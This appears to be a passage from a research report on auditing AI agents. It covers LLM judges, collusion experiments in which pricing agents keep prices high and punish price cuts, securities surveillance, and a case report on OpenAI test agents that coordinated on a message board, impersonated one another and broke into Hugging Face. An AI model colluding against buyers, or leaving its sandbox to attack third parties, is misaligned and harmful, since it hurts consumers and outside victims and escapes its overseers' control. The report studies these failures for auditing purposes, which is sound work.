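**Bias towards a model's own output.** Ma and colleagues cite research showing that models tend to favour their own output, and they use one agent to write a repair and another to review it. Separate agents can still run on the same model, so an auditor should preferably choose a judge from a different developer than the audited agent. CXBench can't measure this bias because both of its judges came from OpenAI. Changing the judge raised the score of glm-5.1, which is not an OpenAI model, more than it raised the score of any OpenAI agent.

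### Letting models propose and rules decide

A common solution to these problems is to have a language model propose events and use rules to reach the verdicts. For example, the model would record event 3 as an approval of 400 euros and event 4 as a payment of 450 euros, and a program would find the violation. The same records always give the same verdict, and an auditor who finds a wrong entry can correct it and rerun the rules without running the model again. This approach also avoids much of the difficulty with long logs, because the model is given short questions about individual messages.

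The division works best for requirements that depend on a few clear facts, such as a limit, a deadline or a notice. It is less suited to a requirement like "make no misleading promise", because deciding whether a promise is misleading already settles most of the verdict. CXBench's mix of fixed rules and a judge's checklist is more realistic for such cases, provided the judge cites the words it relied on.

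Extraction errors also add up. If a model classifies each event correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all the events right for only 86% of verdicts that depend on three events. Some errors matter much more than others, because a false approval can keep the check from flagging any later payment. Kekatos and colleagues' keyword script had a similar problem when it read "Slack" as an approval, which stopped its own rules from firing. An auditor can limit this risk by having two different models extract the events and sending a person the cases where their disagreement changes the verdict.

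A promise that neither model extracts is harder to deal with, because no rule will cover it and no disagreement between the models will flag it for human review. The auditor can estimate how often this happens by having someone read a random sample of the messages in which the models found no promise. If 300 such messages contain no missed promise, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the messages in that group do.

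## Experiments: harmful conduct that breaks no message rule

Fixed rules and language-model judges both need a requirement to check. Agents can meet every written requirement and still harm someone, for example when competing sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. The log in such a case may be complete, accurate and free of violations.

### Valid offers and poor bargains

Albayaydh and Zhao wrote rules for bargaining and auctions as constraints on A2A messages. Under the bargaining rules, each offer must carry the next turn number, the two sides together may not claim more of a good than there is, and nobody may move the deadline. Two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One valued A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite preferences. If each agent takes all of the good it prefers, they score 400 points together. Splitting both goods evenly satisfies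 every rule but yields only 300.

With these rules and a filter that enforced them, two small Llama models each reached a deal in all 30 trials. But their deals averaged only 78% and 83% of the possible total, not far above the 75% from an even split. No agent broke a rule, and an auditor who didn't know the agents' preferences couldn't tell that they could have scored more points. The researchers acknowledge that their filter can't detect manipulation in plain language if the message fits the required format.

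In the trials with free conversation, a faulty program missed some of the deals. One model's measured success rate was 70% at first and 90% in a new run with a corrected program, though some of that rise may be chance because the figures come from different runs. The researchers then read the three remaining failures and recognised two as real agreements, which raised the rate to about 97%. In one of these two, an agent had confirmed the agreed allocation without using the required word "ACCEPT".

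In the auction trials described earlier, the winning bidder valued the item at 90, and the other two bidders valued it at 65 and 40. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. This makes honest bidding the best strategy. One model always bid its true value of 90. The other did so in only 3.3% of trials, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. If the other bidders are honest, any bid in that range wins the item for 65, so the result is the same.

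Without the private values, an auditor can't tell whether a logged bid of 85 came from an honest bidder with a value of 85 or from a bidder with a value of 90 who bid too low. The auction rules make bidders submit a hash of their bid before revealing it, which can show that a bidder didn't change its bid later, but not that the bid matched its valuation. The auditor would need other evidence, such as the operator's instructions to the agent. Dishonest bids did no damage in this auction, but they could give the item to the wrong bidder if the valuations were closer.

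### A market where every quote is valid

Sellers can also keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, by watching each other's prices. Economists call this tacit collusion, and many experiments on it use variants of one simulated market.

Two seller agents offer similar goods that cost them 1 euro per unit. In each round, both quote a price, and the number of units that seller i sells is

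units = 100 × e^(4(2 − pᵢ)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the 1 in the denominator represents buyers' option to buy nothing. At the competitive price of about 1.47 euros, neither seller can earn more by changing its own price alone (a Nash equilibrium). A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.93 euros.

| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | Units A sells | A's profit | B's profit |
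|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 47.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 36.3 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.93 | 62.6 | 41.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.66 | 1.66 | 44.3 | 29.2 | 29.2 |

Suppose the log shows both sellers quoting 1.93 for a hundred rounds. Each quote is a valid number, each seller delivers at the price it quoted, and neither has sent the other a message. The log would pass every check described so far, yet buyers pay 31% more than the competitive price.

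A could earn an extra 7.6 euros in one round by cutting its price to 1.66, but it doesn't. One possible reason is that B would match the cut. If both then stayed at 1.66 for two more rounds, A would lose 4.5 euros in each and end up worse off. Another is that A has never tried a lower price. A hundred rounds at 1.93 are consistent with both explanations.

### From learning algorithms to language models

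Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied this market with Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how profitable each action is in each situation. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They found average profit gains between 0.7 and 0.9, on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

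They then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both usually returned to the old level within five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, although nobody had told them to and they couldn't communicate. However, they needed about 850,000 rounds on average to reach stable behavior in one typical setting, which made the danger look remote.

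Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent was told to maximise long-run profit and saw the prices from the last 100 rounds and its own earlier notes. The researchers tested two prompts in 21 sessions each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The prompt that repeated the importance of profit brought the sellers close to monopoly profits, while the one that mentioned that lower prices usually sell more goods led to lower prices. An August 2026 update of the paper reports that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

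Similar behaviour can arise in financial trading. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), Q-learning programs are given an asset's true value and profit from trading on it. Heavy trading moves the price against them, so they earn more if they all hold back. Across 1,000 simulated sessions in a market with little random trading, their profits were about 10% above the non-collusive level. The programs punished one another by trading aggressively after a large price movement. When the researchers hid past prices from them, the extra profit disappeared.

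In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs also made extra profits, but when the researchers forced one of them to trade aggressively, the others didn't react. They had abandoned aggressive trading after unlucky losses and never learned that it could be profitable. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

Later experiments show that the effect depends heavily on the market and on how firms set up their agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two identical agents with long-run goals set prices 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit and to 7% when one had less access to data. The markup was 36% with three sellers and 3% with five.

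Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested agents selling identical goods, where competition should push prices almost down to cost. Agents that chose a price every round from the full price history kept prices high. Agents that only occasionally set a probability distribution over prices, based on summaries of their own profits, moved toward the competitive level. An auditor therefore needs to know what information an agent received and how often it acted, as well as its model and prompt. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), prompts tuned for profit led to steadier coordination, which carried over to new markets.

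In these pricing experiments, agents could influence each other only through prices, but agents that exchange text can sometimes convey meaning that readers of their messages miss.

### Screens across many traces

Statistical screens look for patterns across thousands of quotes, which might be evidence of collusion even though a single quote of 1.93 is not. According to *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (2020), research on auctions with known collusion found less aggressive bidding, higher prices and more closely correlated bids. The paper also warns that methods assuming perfect equilibrium behaviour generally produce too many false positives.

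Prices can move together for innocent reasons, such as two sellers buying from the same wholesaler, or through competition alone. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that in a market like the one above, a seller maximising only its current profit follows 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut. Fish and colleagues had found that their agents' prices followed the rival's earlier prices, which they interpreted as consistent with reward and punishment. Tran and Yu found the same statistical link in an agent that was instructed to consider only the current round and therefore had no reason to punish anyone.

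Screens can also miss coordination. If both sellers always charge 1.93, there is no price movement to correlate. Like the alert rules used on exchanges, screens are better for choosing cases to review than for deciding them.

### Competitive benchmarks

An auditor can instead compare prices with an estimate of the competitive price, but this estimate depends on costs and demand, which the log may not contain. In the example, 1.93 euros is the monopoly price if each unit costs 1 euro, but the competitive price if each unit costs 1.54 euros. An auditor who assumed the lower cost when the higher one was correct would accuse two honest competitors.

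Even an accurate benchmark doesn't show why prices are high. Before training, one small model in Tran and Yu's experiments charged far more than the monopoly price and earned only 13% of the competitive profit. It was overcharging by mistake, since a cartel trying to maximize its profit wouldn't choose such a price.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a different test, which checks whether a seller priced well given its own market data. The test measures regret, the extra profit the seller could have made by replacing its prices with better ones while market conditions stayed the same. A seller passes if its record shows low regret. In the example, a seller that charges 1.93 when its rival does too has a regret of 7.6 euros per round, because charging 1.66 would have earned it that much more. At the competitive price, its regret is almost zero.

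This avoids having to prove what the sellers intended, but a seller that is merely bad at pricing can also fail. The original audit also required sellers to give every price some chance of being chosen, although a seller may have good reasons never to post some prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) removes this requirement to reduce false positives. The revised audit calculates the highest regret compatible with the data and passes the seller if that is low.

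The audit's record includes each price, the resulting demand and the probabilities from which the seller drew the price. A language-model agent that returns only "1.93" doesn't record those probabilities. The result applies only to the run under audit, and the same agent could behave differently in the next one.

### Rerunning the agents

The most direct way to find out whether a seller would punish a price cut is to make its rival cut the price. Tran and Yu copy the market, including the agents' histories and notes, and force one agent in the copy to cut its price in one round. They let the original and the copy continue with the same random seeds and compare the other agent's prices in the two versions. If that agent reacts more strongly than ordinary profit-seeking would explain, and the cut loses money, they conclude that it enforces the high price.

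They used this test on two pairs of agents built from the same small model. One pair had trained against a rival that always copied their last price, and the other against a rival that regularly undercut them. Both pairs settled on prices of twice their cost.

| Training rival | Profit relative to competition | Reaction to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the last price | 1.50 times | None | Yes |
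| Undercuts | 1.49 times | Matches it in full | No |

The price logs of the two pairs look almost the same, but only the agents trained against the undercutting rival enforced their high price. They did so in only four of nine training runs. In the market tests, a price cut of up to 5% was still profitable, while a cut of 20% lost money. An auditor who tested only a small cut would have concluded that the agents were not enforcing the price.

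Among the models that Tran and Yu prompted to set prices without further training, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. The agents' written reasoning was a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate, but other models mentioned them in up to 16% of their responses without retaliating. A judge that read only the written reasoning could easily raise a false alarm.

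Randomness can also cause false alarms. When Tran and Yu ran two copies without forcing any cut, the copies gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls to models on the researchers' own servers, but in only 23% to 45% of calls through OpenAI's interface. An auditor therefore needs many reruns to separate a reaction from chance. The auditor also needs a working copy of the agents and a realistic copy of their market, and an ordinary log doesn't provide either.

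Changing the agents can be misleading in another way. In a pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), prices in three simulated markets rose to around the monopoly level. When both sellers remained, prices stayed there for all 30 further rounds (10 per market). When the researchers replaced one seller with a fresh agent, both prices were in that range in only 9 of 30 rounds. The new sellers started with even higher prices, so buyers were no better off, even though the lower count makes it look as if the replacement had broken up a cartel.

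### Whether this is collusion

Researchers disagree about what to call this behaviour. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to Dou and colleagues calling it collusion, because collusion means a secret agreement and their paper says that the programs had no agreement, communication or intent. Calvano and colleagues use the word only when a scheme of rewards and punishments keeps prices high. Fish and colleagues define it more broadly, as learning algorithms producing prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word because of its legal meaning.

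Whether Tran and Yu's two pairs colluded depends on the definition. Neither did in Brown's sense, both did under the broad definition, and only the pair that matched price cuts did under Calvano and colleagues'. Competition law has mostly targeted explicit agreements, so high prices alone may not establish an offence.

Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should measure outcomes, because high prices harm consumers however they arise. That harm is a good reason to investigate, but regulators need to know the cause to choose a remedy. When Dou and colleagues' traders were punishing one another, hiding past prices removed their extra profit. Hiding prices would do little about a seller that already ignores its rivals' prices and overcharges because it misreads its market.

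## Deployed systems: company process audits and securities surveillance

Company auditors and securities regulators were checking event records long before language-model agents began to buy goods or trade. Their records mostly describe people and conventional software, so the results don't transfer directly to agents. But the results come from real transactions, and they show how much this kind of checking depends on who must keep records and who can demand them.

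### Purchases that auditors had already checked

A company's procurement records are the nearest real counterpart to the purchase log. In *Process mining of event logs in internal auditing*, Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2012) ran several process-mining analyses on procurement data from a major European financial services provider. The company's internal auditors had already reviewed the data, but the analyses revealed failures of internal control that they had missed. An internal control is a safeguard against error or fraud, such as a rule that the person who orders goods can't also approve the payment.

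Process mining software can replay every transaction, whereas auditors often test only a sample. If 30 of 30,000 purchases lack an approval, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. A full replay would flag all 30 if the log records approvals correctly.

The study can't provide a detection rate because nobody had an independent list of the failures in the data. The first audit clearly missed some, and the process-mining analyses may have missed others.

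Jans and colleagues also explain that auditors value event logs because the information system records events automatically, independently of the person under audit. A clerk who approves a payment late can't easily change the time that the system stores. Tool calls that an agent's software records are likewise independent of the agent, but the seller's "shipped" is a message the seller writes itself.

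*Process Mining of event logs* (Chiu and Jans, 2019), a later field study, evaluated internal controls at a large European bank using the full event log. One analysis grouped cases by variant (the exact sequence of activities) and separated acceptable variants from notable ones. Grouping saves a lot of reading when thousands of purchases follow a few dozen sequences. It would help less with language-model agents, which may take a slightly different route on almost every run.

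Auditors can also combine an event log with the accounts. Stephan, Lahann and Fettke (2021), in *A Case Study on the Application of Process Mining*, paired process mining with tests of journal entries, the individual bookings in a company's accounts. They note that most audit procedures concentrate on conspicuous items in the general ledger. The combination could help catch an overpayment like the one in the purchase log, where the ledger shows 450 euros leaving the account and the process record shows an approval of 400.

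Handler and Preslmayr (2023), auditors at the City of Vienna, describe in *Case Study* how they prepared such a check. The party they were auditing gave them a detailed description of the city's purchase-to-pay process. They found it too complex and reduced it to the steps they needed to answer their questions. They also rewrote those questions several times as they learned which data existed.

But if the audited party's description leaves out a control that the rules require, a model based on that description will treat the control's absence as normal. Auditors of agents have the same problem when the operator describes what the agents should do, so they should compare that description with contracts and written policies.

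### More deviations than anyone can read

In a question-and-answer session published by the BPM Conference, Jans acknowledges that checking every transaction for conformance finds more deviations than auditors can inspect by hand. She says auditors can either go back to sampling or use software to help them sort the deviations into acceptable exceptions and real anomalies.

Sampling can estimate the number of violations without identifying every case. Suppose a check flags 5,000 purchases, and an auditor reads 200 of them at random and finds 10 real violations. The best estimate is 250 violations among the flagged purchases, with a plausible range of roughly 140 to 450. That may be enough to conclude that a control doesn't work, but to recover the money, the auditor would still have to find the other violations.

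Sorting covers every case but can repeat a mistake across many of them. For instance, an auditor might mark a few payments slightly above the approved amount as acceptable because they included delivery. If the software then treats all small excesses as acceptable, it will clear the 450-euro payment too. Periodically reading a random sample of the cleared cases would help catch such errors.

### How regulators follow an order

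Securities surveillance handles far more events than any company audit, and it follows each order across firms. The main US system is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central database of orders in shares and listed options. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, describes its workings in the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Surveillance based on such a system goes through these steps:

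1. **Reporting.** Brokers and exchanges report every order they originate or receive. They also report each time they route, modify, cancel or execute one.
2. **Identifying the customer.** The system generates a customer identifier that stays the same across brokers and accounts.
3. **Timing.** Each report carries a timestamp from a clock that the firm has to keep close to official time.
4. **Linking.** The central database joins the reports about one order into a single history.
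5. **Alerting.** Programs search the linked histories for suspicious patterns.
6. **Review.** An analyst examines the orders behind an alert, may ask the firm for more records, and closes the case or refers it for enforcement.

The linking step uses what the SEC calls a daisy chain. Suppose a customer sends an order to broker A, which passes it to broker B, which sends it to an exchange. Each firm has its own number for the order. At each handover, sender and receiver both report an identifier for the routed order, so the database can match the two reports. It then gives the whole chain one CAT order number. This resembles the checks for unmatched messages between firms described earlier, except that reporting is compulsory and every firm uses the same format.

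Clocks matter because not all events have such a link. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC proposed new federal clock requirements in November 2026. Firms would have to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, and clocks used only for manual orders and allocation reports within one second. They would also have to check the clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the synchronisation logs for at least three years.

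If two clocks may each be off by 50 milliseconds, they can differ by 100, so their timestamps can't determine the order of two events less than 100 milliseconds apart. That is a long time in electronic trading. For handovers on the same daisy chain, causal order still determines the sequence.

### From the flash crash to 154 trillion events

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. This "flash crash" showed that regulators could not fully track trades across the market, according to InvestmentNews' *Court strikes down SEC CAT funding plan, puts broker-dealer costs under fire* (2025).

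Regulators had plenty of data at the time, but it was scattered. "Electronic blue sheets", which brokers filled in on request, listed executed trades without the orders that led to them. One audit trail covered Nasdaq-listed and some other shares, and another covered options. To combine these sources, analysts had to translate them into one format and match records that sometimes shared no identifying field. The SEC calls the process cumbersome, slow and prone to error.

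The SEC published its proposal for a consolidated audit trail on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the flash crash. It was also responding to a broader change, as trading had become fast, electronic and spread over many venues. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, and the exchanges declared the system fully in place in July 2024.

The CAT still wouldn't contain everything needed to reconstruct the flash crash. The official investigation placed a large sale of stock-index futures near the start of the sell-off, and the CAT doesn't cover futures, so its records could be complete for every product it covers and still omit that sale.

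Under the 2016 plan, the system was expected to take in about 14.6 trillion records a year. It took in 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024, when the average was roughly 600 billion per trading day. Costs also grew, from an estimated 55.8 million dollars a year in 2016 to a budget of more than 248 million in 2025. The 2026 budget is lower, at about 156 million.

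Storage and processing are very cheap per event, though. According to another SEC order, the CAT's operating company put its 2024 cloud fees at $135 million, which works out to less than $1 per million events. Fixed fields make this possible, because a program can process a cancellation without interpreting any text. A language-model judge that needs hundreds of thousands of tokens per run could not read a log of this size.

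### How accurate the reports are

Regulators regularly publish figures on the quality of the reports, but few operators of agents do the same. The CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026) gives error rates of 0.1789% for shares and 0.2010% for options in June 2026. The error rate is the number of brokers' compliance errors divided by the number of records processed. The rates vary from month to month, and in March the CAT NMS Plan reported 0.4606% for shares, more than twice the June figure, and 0.1420% for options.

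These rates are low, but an investigation usually needs several correct reports. If errors were independent, a history that depends on ten reports about shares would have a 1.8% chance of containing at least one error at the June rate and a 4.5% chance at the March rate. In practice errors probably cluster, for example when one firm's software fails. Many errors also do little harm. The CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update* (2026) counts late reports as errors, along with rejected reports and failed links within and between firms, but a late report can still be accurate.

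The error rate counts only errors that a person or program notices. If broker B fails to report an order it received from broker A, the omission can be detected because A's report has no match. But if a broker takes an order from its own customer, cancels it in-house and never reports it, no other firm's report reveals the omission.

The error rate also covers only the reports, not the alerts that surveillance programs generate from them. At this scale, even a rule that wrongly fired once per billion events would produce about 600 false alerts every trading day. If each took half an hour to review, they would occupy nearly 40 analysts full-time. Useful rules therefore combine several conditions to be selective enough, as the next example does.

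### One spoofing alert

Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can trade against them. The orders create a false impression of supply or demand, which can move the price in favour of another order by the same trader.

In the invented log below, a share's best bid is $20.00 and its best offer is $20.02. Customer 17 trades through broker A on exchange 1 and through broker B on exchange 2.

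| Event | Seconds after 10:00 | Venue | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | Exchange 1 | Customer 17 offers to sell 500 shares at 20.03 |
| 2 | 1.2 | Exchange 2 | Customer 17 bids for 10,000 shares at 19.99 |
| 3 | 1.9 | Exchange 2 | Customer 17 bids for 10,000 shares at 19.98 |
| 4 | 3.1 | Exchange 1 | Another trader buys the 500 shares at 20.03 |
| 5 | 3.4 | Exchange 2 | Customer 17 cancels the bid at 19.99 |
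| 6 | 3.5 | Exchange 2 | Customer 17 cancels the bid at 19.98 |

An alert rule could apply when a customer's open orders on one side of the market are at least ten times as large as their order on the other side. It would fire if the smaller order executes and the customer then cancels at least 90% of the larger orders within one second of that trade. Here customer 17's bids are 40 times as large as the offer, and the customer cancels all of them within 0.4 seconds, so the rule fires.

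Whether anyone can apply this rule depends on the data:

| Record | Events it contains | What an analyst would see |
|---|---|---|
| Executed trades only | 4 | A sale of 500 shares |
| Exchange 1 or broker A | 1 and 4 | An offer that another trader accepted |
| Exchange 2 or broker B | 2, 3, 5 and 6 | Two large bids, withdrawn after about two seconds |
| All reports, without a shared customer identifier | 1 to 6 | Orders from two seemingly unrelated accounts |
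| All reports, with a shared customer identifier | 1 to 6 | The pattern that triggers the alert |

The first row describes the electronic blue sheets, which omit cancelled orders. The SEC notes that investigators therefore use the CAT's order data when looking into spoofing and similar manipulation.

The accuracy of the timestamps matters too. The first cancellation was recorded 300 milliseconds after the trade, so clocks that are each accurate to within 50 milliseconds put the two events in the right order. If the recorded gap had been 60 milliseconds, customer 17 might have cancelled before the trade.

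### Why the customer cancelled

Even with accurate data, the alert doesn't prove spoofing, because the same six events have an innocent explanation. A trader who posts both bids and offers may take the purchase at 20.03 as a sign that the price is rising. The bids at 19.98 and 19.99 are then out of date, so the trader's software withdraws them to post higher ones.

Later events can help distinguish repricing from spoofing. If customer 17 bids for 20,000 shares at 20.00 and 20.01 a moment later, repricing becomes much more plausible. Spoofing becomes much more plausible if the customer next bids for 500 shares, places large offers above the market and cancels them once the small bid executes.

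Repetition is stronger evidence, but only if the investigator knows how often similar orders by other traders execute. Suppose customer 17 placed 50 large orders in a month and none of them executed. If comparable honest orders each had an independent 20% chance of executing before being cancelled, the probability of 50 failures in a row would be about 1 in 70,000. If the chance was only 2%, as it might be for orders further from the current price that stay open only briefly, the probability would be 36%.

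Investigators can also ask for evidence outside the order log, such as the trader's messages, the settings of the trading software and an explanation of the strategy. For an AI trading agent, they would also want the operator's instructions and a record of the information the agent had when it placed the orders. They should treat the agent's written reasoning with caution, because in the pricing experiments described earlier, some models mentioned retaliation without retaliating.

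The CAT no longer contains the customer's name. Changes that the SEC approved in January 2026 let the exchanges remove names, addresses and years of birth. An analyst can still follow customer 17 across brokers but has to ask a broker who that is. This protects the privacy of millions of investors who have done nothing wrong, but adds a step to each investigation.

### Violations that nobody detects

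No surveillance system can count the violations it misses. A rise in spoofing cases may mean that traders spoof more often or that regulators have got better at detecting it. The share of alerts that analysts close without action isn't the false-alarm rate, because analysts close some alerts when the trading was innocent and others when they can't prove intent.

Two independent checks of the same data do allow a rough estimate of the total, with a method that ecologists use to count animals:

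estimated total = (found by check A × found by check B) / found by both

Suppose internal auditors find 20 breaches in a purchasing log, process mining finds 60, and 12 breaches are found by both. The estimated total is 20 × 60 / 12 = 100. Together, the two checks found 68 different breaches, so about 32 would remain undetected.

The estimate assumes that breaches found by one check are no more likely than others to be found by the second. Usually they are, because blatant breaches are easy for both checks to find. The results then overlap more than the formula assumes, which makes the estimate too low. The formula also can't account for breaches that neither check can find, such as a bribe that left no entry in the log.

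### What agent logs would need

Securities surveillance works across firms because the law gives regulators several things that MCP and A2A don't provide.

| Feature | US trading in shares and options | Agents that use MCP and A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identity | One customer identifier across brokers | Agents describe themselves in Agent Cards, and one operator can run several agents |
| Compulsory reporting | Brokers and exchanges must report | MCP recommends logging, and in A2A the agent doing the work decides which messages to keep |
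| Fixed message types | Order events have prescribed fields | Tool calls have schemas, but promises and approvals may be free text |
| Common time | Rules limit clock errors | A2A messages have no field for the sending time |
| Central store | One database links reports from all firms | Each firm keeps its own log, if any |
| Power to demand more | Regulators can require firms to hand over records | Usually depends on a contract, a court or the rules of a particular industry |

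The need to know who operates an agent is perhaps the easiest to underestimate. If customer 17 had used two trading agents from different vendors and nothing linked them to the same customer, each agent's log would have looked ordinary. A shared identifier for each agent's operator would fix this. It needn't reveal the operator to everyone, as the CAT's use of identifiers without names shows.

The power to demand more records may matter most, because a log is often only the start of an inquiry. The buyer in the purchase log cannot make the seller disclose its tool calls or the carrier confirm the parcel. A court could order both, but a buyer is unlikely to sue over a 400-euro purchase.

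A company that runs all its own agents can create most of these features. It can give each agent an identity, set the log format, store everything in one place and require staff to explain what happened. An online marketplace could impose similar conditions on the agents that trade there. No one can impose them on unrelated firms whose agents interact on the open internet, so audits across those firms will depend more on voluntary cooperation than securities surveillance does.

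An AI agent that trades US shares through a broker is already subject to much of this system. The broker must report the agent's orders like anyone else's. But those reports don't include the prompt, the documents the agent read or its exchanges with other agents, which an investigator would need to find out why it placed an order.

### Who should own and pay for the trail

Sixteen years after the first proposal, the CAT's ownership and funding are still in dispute. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement that the SEC had approved in 2023. According to the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), the court found that the SEC had failed to justify letting exchanges pass their share of the fees on to brokers and hadn't included the system's actual costs in its economic analysis. The court didn't object to how the arrangement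 divided the fees.

In March 2026 the SEC approved a temporary replacement, under which exchanges and other self-regulatory organisations pay one third of the fees, buyers' brokers another third and sellers' brokers the rest. The exchanges can't introduce new fees to pass their third directly to brokers. Brokers will not be billed under this arrangement after 31 March 2028. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities have challenged it in the same appeals court. In its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026), the industry association SIFMA asked to support them.

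The SEC's November 2026 proposal goes further. According to Legis1, the SEC would take over the CAT from 29 exchanges and associations, and Congress would pay for it. Firms would report substantially the same data as now. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC hasn't set a date for a final rule.

Few participants in this dispute are neutral about costs. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers under the SEC's supervision, has supported a consolidated trail for years and calls the CAT's role essential in a June comment letter (FINRA, 2026). A FINRA subsidiary operates the system. Brokers who object to the fees would benefit from lower ones. A shared log for agents would raise the same questions of who pays, who may read it and who decides what goes in.

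### Current duties to keep agent records

FINRA warns in the *GenAI* chapter of its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and that the outcomes of complicated, multi-step tasks can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing logs of prompts and outputs, recording which model version was in use and when, and having people review outputs.

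These are suggestions, and the chapter creates no separate duty to keep a complete trace of every agent run. The existing rules on matters such as supervision and record-keeping are binding whatever technology a firm uses. A broker must therefore work out which of an agent's messages and actions count as records it has to keep.

Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists types of agent that FINRA's member firms are beginning to explore, including agents that execute trades and agents that monitor alerts or trading activity for manipulation. A firm could have one agent place orders and another review the resulting alerts. Keeping full logs of both would be wise, because if the reviewing agent wrongly closes an alert, there is no further sign of the problem.

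The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires logging only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Their providers and the organisations that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. An agent that only buys office supplies would probably fall outside these requirements.

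The Act as adopted in 2024 was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to those in certain regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A firm should check the amended text for its type of system before relying on the original dates.

Even where the duty applies, the logs may not be enough to settle a dispute. The Act lists purposes the logs must serve, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation, but for most systems it doesn't specify which fields to record. A log could therefore comply without linking each payment to its approval. Six months is also short for commercial disputes. A buyer who discovers an overpayment at the end of the financial year may find that the seller has already deleted its log.

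## Case reports: incidents and disputes reconstructed from records

After an incident with AI agents, investigators and courts often have only the records that happen to survive or that a company agrees to share, whereas securities regulators can demand the records they lack. The three cases below concern a ban on contact between agents, an order to change nothing in a database, and a statement to an airline customer. In each case, the records were enough to answer some questions, but the answers to others had to be inferred.

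### Two companies, one break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must use a known flaw in a program to obtain a secret text called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but many exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and between July 11 and 13 hundreds took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One cause was that some tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these 198.

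When Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, neither it nor OpenAI had linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies made the connection on July 20 by comparing records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Matching identifiers across two firms' logs is much stronger evidence than either log alone.

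The headline of Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, suggests that outsiders at first learned more from the victim than from the agents' operator. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published the fullest account of the agents' conduct a month later in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

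### Tracing messages to agents

METR estimates that there were roughly 1,200 agents on the board. A text search for the board's location returned 1,196 transcripts. To check whether important participants were missing, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for their authors. It found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more.

METR concluded that its transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 can't quite support "well over", since the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 95% to almost 100%. But this doesn't affect the main finding, that supposedly isolated agents communicated on a large scale. There is little doubt about that, because METR had both the message and the action that produced it for most of the sample.

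The names on the board would have been weaker evidence, because any agent could post under any name. One agent admitted to impersonating another by accident. Some agents then began signing their messages, and 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. A signature showed only that a message came from the same keyholder as others signed with that key, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

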